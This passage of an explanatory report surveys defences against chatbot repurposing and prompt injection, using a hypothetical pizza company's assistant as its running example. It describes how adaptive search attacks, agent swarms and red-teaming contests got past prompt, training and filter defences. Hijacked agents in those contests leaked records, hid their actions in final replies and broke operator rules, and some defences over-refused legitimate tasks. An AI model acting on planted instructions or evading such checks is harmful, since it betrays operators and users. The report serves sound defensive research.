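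L_accept = ‖r(x_a) − r′(x_a)‖²

L_reject = max(0, cos(r(x_r), r′(x_r))).

Here r and r′ are the model's representations of a request before and after training. The first loss keeps the representation of an accepted request x_a unchanged. The second pushes the representation of a rejected request x_r until it is at right angles to the original, where the cosine is zero. The model can then no longer answer rejected requests properly, and often repeats the same token. An operator would want to replace that output with a polite refusal.

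In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and writing stories, and reject mathematics and simulated programs. "Unfamiliar requests" are kinds that appeared in neither set of training examples:

| Method | Task score | Accepted tasks wrongly refused | Known off-topic tasks refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
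| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | not applicable | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the task score, but the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than a model given only the system prompt. It had learned to reject mathematics and simulated programs rather than everything outside its job. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training examples of requests to refuse were more varied, so an operator should collect many kinds of off-topic request. The operator may not need many of each kind, since most methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

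Yunis and colleagues also attacked the trained models, for example with fake system prompts, earlier on-topic turns and requests that another model rewrote repeatedly. Circuit breakers and the probe generally resisted these attacks best, but the researchers concluded that no method was close to perfect. The probe tended to refuse legitimate requests, while circuit breakers were hard to tune and could change sharply with slightly more or less training.

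### Whether the other abilities are gone

A model that refuses to write code may still be able to write it. Yunis and colleagues compared internal representations before and after training, and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed them only near the end of the prompt, so most of what the model computed about an off-topic request was still there. Circuit breakers changed the representations throughout the prompt, which may explain why they resisted attacks better.

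Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to make models forget everything outside one field. They had each model generate varied text, then trained it to make every possible next token about equally likely on that text. At the same time, they trained it on medical or mathematical questions it should still answer. The combined loss is

L = λ L_forget + (1 − λ) L_retain,

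where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. When the model's predictions for a request are close to uniform, the surrounding software returns a fixed refusal.

The tests covered four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training the models to retain only medical knowledge cut the jailbreak success rate from between 10% and 53% to 0.3% or less, and changed average scores on medical multiple-choice questions by about 3 points at most. Training them instead to forget 40,000 listed harmful examples left the rate at 21% to 42%, and listing everything dangerous was harder than specifying what to keep.

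These attacks asked for harmful content, not free code, so the best evidence on ordinary off-topic work comes from other tests of the medical models. OLMo 2 7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, but its score on easy science questions fell only from 76% to 48%. Guessing would score 25% on the science questions. Many of the general requests that still worked were close to medicine, such as questions about health and biology.

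The abilities that seemed to disappear were mostly still there but suppressed. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the medical models on just 400 general examples, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. The model must have kept its harmful knowledge, because so few examples of everyday requests could hardly have retaught it so much.

Suppression may be enough for a chatbot, because customers can type messages but can't retrain the model. But if the operator later updates the model with routine fine-tuning, that could restore what the earlier training suppressed. Fine-tuning for a job can also weaken safety training by itself. When Sasaki and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B only on medical examples, with no forgetting, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from 18% to 60%.

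### Why operators still choose general models

Even a narrow assistant needs a broad command of language. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a model from scratch on only examples from its field, it scored almost zero because it never learned to produce basic language. For example, a pizza shop's assistant has to handle customers who misspell words, switch languages or ask how many pizzas will feed forty children, and a model learns to do this from text unrelated to pizza.

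A general model is also easier to change. If Marlow's starts selling catering packages, it can add a sentence to the system prompt, whereas a specialised model might refuse questions about them until someone retrains it. The published experiments mostly used small open models, which are weaker than the models an operator can rent. Marlow's would have to run its own copy of such a model and repeat the training whenever it switched to a better one.

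Preventing off-topic use would rarely save enough to pay for this work. If each off-topic program costs two cents, Marlow's would have to prevent 50,000 of them to recover $1,000 of engineering time. Specialised training makes more sense for a medical or financial assistant, where an answer outside its field could hurt someone, or for a small fixed task such as sorting couriers' notes.

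## System designs and service limits that contain a hijacked agent

Prompts, filters and training make a model harder to fool, but a persistent attacker may still succeed. An operator can therefore build the surrounding software to limit the damage a fooled model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this standard with current language models. An agent built for one application has a better chance because its operator can remove abilities the job doesn't require.

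They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never reads the results | Make it pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
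| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes a reply | Influence the request that the model extracts from the message |

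Most of these designs are aimed at planted text. The action selector and context minimisation can also limit what a customer gets by typing.

### An assistant that picks from a list

Suppose Marlow's rebuilds its assistant as an action selector with six permitted actions:

1. Show a branch's opening hours.
2. Show the price and description of a menu item.
3. Show the allergens in a menu item.
4. Show the status of the customer's latest order.
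5. Request a refund for one of the customer's last three orders, giving one of four reasons.
6. Pass the conversation to an employee.

The model reads the customer's message and returns the name of an action, plus a branch, menu item, order or reason if the action needs one. The software rejects any other output. If the output is valid, the software carries out the action. Customers never see text that the model wrote, because the software fills in a reply that an employee wrote in advance, such as "Your order left the shop at 18:40 and should arrive by 19:05."

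A customer might still convince the model that writing Python is part of its job, but the model has no way to deliver the program. If Marlow's has 20 branches and 80 menu items, the model can make only 194 different choices:

20 + 80 + 80 + 1 + (3 × 4) + 1 = 194.

Each choice carries at most log₂(194) ≈ 7.6 bits, compared with the roughly 8,300 bits calculated earlier for a 500-token reply. Marlow's has in effect turned its language model back into a classifier, but one that needs no training examples and can handle misspelled questions.

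The design works only if every choice comes from a fixed list. If the model could write the refund reason in its own words, and the reply repeated that reason to the customer, the model could write a Python program as the reason.

The refund action also leaves the decision to ordinary software, which checks that the order belongs to the customer, cost no more than $30 and arrived late. The model never reads the courier's note, so a command hidden in it has no effect. A customer can still falsely claim that a pizza arrived cold, as they could over the phone.

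Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a looser version for a furniture shop's chatbot. The software compares each message with a list of approved requests and proceeds only if the message is similar enough to one of them. They also consider a simple topic filter, but a mixed request like Chema Alonso's could get past it.

### Customers who get worse service

The rebuilt assistant can't work out how many pizzas to order for forty children. It can show the price of a large margherita or pass the customer to an employee, who may not be available. It also handles messages poorly when they raise two problems at once, such as a late order with a missing drink. A customer who writes in Polish gets an English reply unless Marlow's has translated its templates, and an upset customer gets the same wording as everyone else.

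These failures cost money too. If Marlow's receives 1,000 messages a day and the new design sends an extra 50 of them to employees at $3 each, that adds $150 a day, as much as generating 7,500 off-topic programs at two cents each. A small pizza chain would probably never receive that many off-topic requests in a day unless someone connected a script to its chatbot.

Context minimisation is less restrictive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into offering a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from only the query and the results. Marlow's could answer menu questions this way and keep a natural tone. However, if the query can contain arbitrary text, it might still include a request for Python code.

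Marlow's could also combine the two approaches, using fixed replies for refunds, prices and allergens, and a free-writing model without tools for everything else. A customer could still get that model to write an essay, but not to make a payment.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM design for agents that must read untrusted text and then act. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and uses the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

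The privileged model can use the quarantined model's answers without receiving their text. For example, it can have the quarantined model extract an email address from a document. Ordinary software stores the address under a name such as VAR, and the privileged model then issues a command to email VAR. The software substitutes the real address when it sends the email. Because the privileged model receives only the name, an instruction hidden in the document never reaches it.

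Separating the models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still change the data those actions use. For example, hidden text might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would then send the email there instead of to the intended recipient.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds protection for the data. Suppose a customer asks Marlow's to refund a pizza if the courier's note confirms that it was late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps, which for this request would be roughly as follows.

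First, the privileged model reads the customer's message and the descriptions of the available tools, but no order data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
order = get_latest_order()
late = ask_quarantined_model("Does this note report a delay?",
                             order.courier_note, yes_or_no)
if late:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It tags each value with "capabilities" that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.

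When the program reaches the second line, the quarantined model reads the courier's note and answers yes or no. The interpreter stores the answer under the name "late" without showing it to the privileged model.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the data going into it and the tags on that data. Marlow's could write a policy that denies any refund whose amount came from a courier's note, and another that stops the assistant from emailing order details to anyone but the customer.

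CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add actions to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A note telling the assistant to refund every order in the database wouldn't work, because the program has no line that does this. The courier could still trigger the existing refund line by making the quarantined model answer yes, but they could do the same by falsely writing that the pizza was late.

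### What CaMeL assumes

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's message is trustworthy. If a customer copies text from an attacker's website into the chat, CaMeL treats all of it as the customer's own request.

CaMeL also depends on correct tags and policies. If Marlow's mistakenly marked couriers' notes as trusted, CaMeL would enforce its rules using the wrong tag. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a large company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

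Information can also leak indirectly. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. The program never sends the number, but anyone with the page's access log can learn it by counting the visits. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which relied on an error that the attacker could trigger.

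### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84% without it. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, possibly from an earlier version of CaMeL's results.

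Later tests found larger drops in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In *PIPETTE* (2026), CaMeL completed 58% of AgentDojo's tasks with a small Qwen model and 41% with a small Llama model without an attack. Writing a correct program in advance is evidently harder for weaker models.

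CaMeL has trouble with tasks where the next step depends on something the agent has yet to read. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model needs the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is harder still, because CaMeL is designed to prevent emails from determining the agent's actions.

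*AgentDyn* (2026) tests more open-ended tasks, including ones where text in the environment contains instructions that the agent needs. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, and notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. Missing policies may therefore partly explain the result, but an operator would also have to write them.

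Extra work also makes replies slower, and a customer asking for opening hours would get little in return for the delay. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts or filters, partly because it writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool calls. On 17 computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL produced about 456,000 output tokens, compared with 13,000 for an unprotected agent.

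### Successors and products

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which the first read a database of job applicants, the second wrote a summary, and the third sent it to a colleague. The first two agents safely handled a command planted in the database as untrusted data. But the second agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

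Multi-CaMeL sends instructions between agents separately from untrusted data. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though it might not resist stronger ones.

CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the privileged model's program before any of it runs. For example, it can reject a plan that might issue a refund without first getting approval, send the model a description of the problem and prompt it for another plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the refund, after running the earlier steps.

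*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps the private data itself away from the model. For example, the model receives a reference number and a short summary of an invoice, then proposes an email. Separate software approves that exact email, so changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. The software inserts the real invoice when it sends the email. With GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%.

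Some of these ideas have reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, an experimental feature for developers who use its Agent Framework. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private, and checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental features in GitHub's command-line coding assistant and in the software that connects agents to GitHub.

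If Marlow's used FIDES and let its main model read couriers' notes, each note would make the rest of the conversation untrusted. If the refund tool refused untrusted conversations, an employee would then have to approve every refund. By default, FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model and sending it to a quarantined model. However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's data as trusted.

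### Why CaMeL would still write an essay

CaMeL protects Marlow's data and actions from a courier's note, but it doesn't keep a customer on topic. If a customer asks for an essay about Napoleon, the privileged model treats the request as trusted and could write a one-line program that gets the essay from the quarantined model and returns it. The program doesn't issue a refund, send an email or read private data, so a policy protecting those actions wouldn't block it.

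Planted text can still affect what the assistant writes. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL explicitly excludes harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the user's first message and checking the final reply, but both checks are filters and can make the mistakes described earlier.

CaMeL and the six-action assistant therefore suit different jobs. CaMeL's drawbacks may be reasonable for an office assistant that reads strangers' emails and has many tools. A pizza company benefits more from restricting its chatbot's replies. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. This advice covers a chatbot that can only discuss pizza toppings.

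### Login, permissions and limits

Marlow's can also use controls that companies apply to any online service. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend making users log in and giving an agent no more access than the person using it has. This is the principle of least privilege, which also means removing any other access the job doesn't need. The order lookup at Marlow's should therefore take the customer's identity from the login, not from a number typed into the chat. A hijacked model then can't retrieve a stranger's order, because the tool only looks up orders for the logged-in customer.

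Logging in also lets Marlow's count each customer's messages. But accounts are easy to create, as the people who exploited ChatPRD's free trials showed, so Marlow's might reserve longer conversations for customers who have already placed an order. Someone who only wants opening hours shouldn't have to register, since the website can show those without using a model.

The limits have to operate on the company's server. ChipotlAI Max sent requests to Chipotle's bot without using the chat window, so a limit built into the window would not have affected those requests. Marlow's should keep the conversation history on its server too, since the plugin study found that visitors could forge a history stored in their browsers.

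*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) recommends limiting both the requests that reach an agent and the calls it makes to other services. A limit on incoming messages alone would not stop a planted review from making the assistant repeat a search fifty times for one customer. Such attacks fall under OWASP's category of unbounded consumption. Researchers have begun to study them separately, and *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence for agents with tools.

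A spending alarm can alert Marlow's when its bill rises unusually fast. It would catch a script sending thousands of requests, but probably not a few dozen people doing homework. A hard limit that switches off the chatbot caps the loss, but it also lets an attacker shut the service down for everyone by using up the budget. Limits on each account make this attack harder.

### Calculating the daily loss

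The amount that off-topic requests cost each day is

daily loss = N × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out).

N is the number of requests, T_in and T_out are the input and output tokens in each request, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. These are assumed prices for illustration, not a particular provider's. If each request uses 3,000 input tokens, including the system prompt, and produces a 2,000-token program, it costs

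3,000 × $0.000002 + 2,000 × $0.00001 = $0.026.

A script that sends 100,000 requests a day would cost Marlow's $2,600. The table shows how this changes if Marlow's limits replies to 300 tokens and each account to 30 messages a day:

| Limits | Requests per day | Cost per request | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $0.026 | $2,600 |
| Reply length only | 100,000 | $0.009 | $900 |
| Messages only, one account | 30 | $0.026 | $0.78 |
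| Both, one account | 30 | $0.009 | $0.27 |
| Both, 100 accounts | 3,000 | $0.009 | $27 |

Limiting the number of messages helps far more than shortening replies, because Marlow's pays to process the system prompt for every request, however short the reply.

A length limit can increase the cost of each program. If a user asked for the 2,000-token program in seven parts, Marlow's would pay for the same output but would process the system prompt seven times, along with a growing conversation history. The total would be about 7.5 cents instead of 2.6. With a limit of 30 messages a day, though, the user could get only four complete programs daily.

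The length limit also affects genuine customers. Three hundred tokens is enough for a delivery update but may cut off a full list of allergens, so Marlow's would do better to show such lists from a template.

### Whether metering is enough

These figures support treating repurposing mainly as a problem of metering and access. A message limit applies whatever the request is about, so nobody can get around it by mentioning pizza in a request for Python code. It also doesn't turn away genuine customers for asking unusual questions, and few people need to send a pizza company more than 30 messages in a day. An operator that has capped its loss at a few dollars can reasonably accept some off-topic use.

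But a message limit does little to prevent reputational harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a chatbot to write something off-topic, funny or insulting to the company and then publishes it. They consider keeping the chatbot on topic the largest problem in their furniture shop example. DPD's bot insulted its own company in one short conversation, so a limit of 30 messages a day would not have prevented it.

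Legal risk doesn't depend much on the number of messages either. One false statement about a refund could lead to a claim, and one wrong answer about nuts could harm someone with an allergy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that companies in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance may face legal restrictions on what their chatbots write about competitors.

Marlow's can therefore rely on metering for harmless requests, such as those for Python programs, where its main loss is the money spent answering them. It should use fixed replies for refunds, prices and allergens, because one wrong answer about any of these can cost more than a year of unwanted Python programs.

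## Adaptive attacks and red-teaming contests against the defences

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and revises it after each failure. Testing a defence this way can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses. Suppose Marlow's buys a filter, and it blocks all 500 known injections in a test. The vendor may have trained the filter on some of those texts, and a real attacker can write different ones and reword any message the assistant refuses.

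Attackers look for cases where a defence fails, so its record against old attacks poorly predicts how it will do against new ones.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences were of four kinds:

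- **Prompts:** Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Training:** circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a second task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and look for signs that the input has interfered with it.

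The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The attacker could have access to the model's parameters, to its output probabilities, or only to its outputs. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing texts, scoring them, keeping the best and using those to write the next batch. In the version they used most, a language model revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

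These are the results of that search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, compared with the benchmark's standard fixed injection:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
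| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A vendor could add any of these products to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully report a 0% success rate for the fixed attack, although the rate was already 0% without the product. Mia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure how much a defence adds to the model's own resistance.

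Some of the defences may have helped a little. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues warn that results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The remaining five defences did no better. The search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for fixed attacks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against circuit breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ.

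The experiment on Data Sentinel is the closest to repurposing. The operator's prompt told a model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to label the text as spam or normal instead. The attack got past the defence, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Swapping the two tasks gave a similar result. Neither task is harmful, so safety training would not make the model refuse.

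Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in those designs, text that arrives after the planning stage can't change the plan. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on prompts, training or filters, but not against defences that restrict what the agent can do.

### What human attackers added

An attacker who knows the defence and gets a score after each try has advantages that a customer at Marlow's lacks. The human contest in the same study partly addresses this objection. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the organisers did not tell them which defences they faced, or whether there were any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

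On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it pools many people's attempts against a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

Most individual attempts failed. For example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. But someone can still eventually get past a defence that stops nearly every attempt, and the same pattern has appeared in larger contests.

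### Public contests against agents with stated rules

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules.

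The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and ran them on 19 models. A single attack got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to get most models to break them in nearly every job. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with proven attacks, which is realistic once people share them online.

A few of the targets resemble repurposing. In one, participants had to get an agent to write in a language that its system prompt forbade, which breaks the operator's rule without harming anyone. Another forbidden output was song lyrics, which the operator also had copyright reasons to forbid. Such targets are harder to judge than they seem. One participant passed the automatic check for French by getting an agent to repeat "week-end" 100 times.

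Most of the other targets the paper describes involve harm. Participants had to make agents reveal another patient's medical records, delete a user's calendar, sell insulin at ten times the legal price, or email people to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. This gives Marlow's more reason to worry about text planted in the courier's note than about what the customer types.

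*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a smaller contest in September 2025 that also had separate challenges for the two kinds of goal. The 217 active players tried 11 challenges. They solved about 82.5% of those that involved manipulating a model's output and 74.6% of those that involved extracting protected data. Almost everyone finished the first challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

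Gray Swan's next large contest dealt only with planted text and harmful actions, such as putting a back door into a program. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what it had done. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

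Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in only 13. But the attacks that worked on Opus also worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Outsiders usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

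### Injection rates that AI companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish results for their own models, usually in the system cards that accompany a release. Anthropic has reported how success grows with repeated attempts, and VentureBeat cited figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

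The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, in which adaptive injections succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so these rates may already be out of date.

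Google's most informative result comes from a separate study. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. They could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The strongest attacker used Gemini 4 Argon, and the target models had none of the external defences that Google adds to its products:

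| Target model | Scenarios in which the model resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios in which it resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues also cite Google's own safety report, in which attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The same models can therefore resist almost all the old attacks and still fail against new ones.

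These results don't support a ranking of the three companies. VentureBeat compared an Anthropic figure of 31.5% with an OpenAI score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's figure is an adaptive attacker's success rate per attempt in 129 browser environments. OpenAI's is a robustness score, where higher is better, against known attacks on one type of system.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

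P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The table applies the formula to this rate and to three of the rates reported above:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the errors this causes go in both directions.

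The formula overestimates attackers' success because targets differ in difficulty. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, it predicts that an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86% of the time and almost certainly within 200. The actual success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some test cases were probably easy to break and others very hard, so more attempts at the hard ones achieved little. Attackers also run out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

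Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the formula too optimistic. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have resisted all 320 in about 74% of them:

0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.74.

It actually did so in 66%, which suggests that the later attempts were better than the earlier ones.

Earlier messages in a conversation also affect whether an attack succeeds. Cisco (2026) found that success rates for single-message attacks poorly predicted success rates in longer conversations. The difference was as large as 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and it went in the opposite direction for some other models. Once someone finds an attack that works, other people can copy it, so their first attempt is much more likely to succeed than the average suggests.

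### Whether training is winning

These results may mean that training against injections works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's work on hardening its models. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon did much better against the agent swarm than the Flash models, but it is also a more capable model, so training against injections may not explain the whole difference.

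The results can also be read to mean that a persistent attacker still wins. People found attacks that worked on every model in both Gray Swan contests, and the agent swarm broke even Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios.

Both readings are right, because training lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the contests show that the chance has not reached zero. When the chance per attempt is small, cutting it by a factor of ten means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which helps when attempts are slow, expensive or limited. With the limit of 30 messages a day suggested earlier, a customer with a 1% chance per message would succeed on about 26% of days. At 0.1%, this falls to 3%, or about one day a month, and few people would keep trying that long to get a free Python program.

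The courier is a harder case. If 0.1% of notes succeed, a courier who writes one for each of 20 deliveries a day would get an undeserved refund about every 50 days without extra effort. The refund tool still needs its own checks, however good the model is.

The advantage can also disappear if attackers get better models and the defender keeps the old one. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the attackers used Flash models, and in 87% of scenarios when they used Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 73% when attackers used the same model to 34% when they used Argon. Marlow's would probably choose a cheaper model for a pizza chatbot, so the results for Flash and the open models may be more relevant to it than each company's best figures.

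### How little of this concerns harmless requests

Most of the contests and company tests involve harmful goals, which can make a model look better at staying on task than it is. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may refuse a request because it looks like an attack, rather than because of where the request came from.

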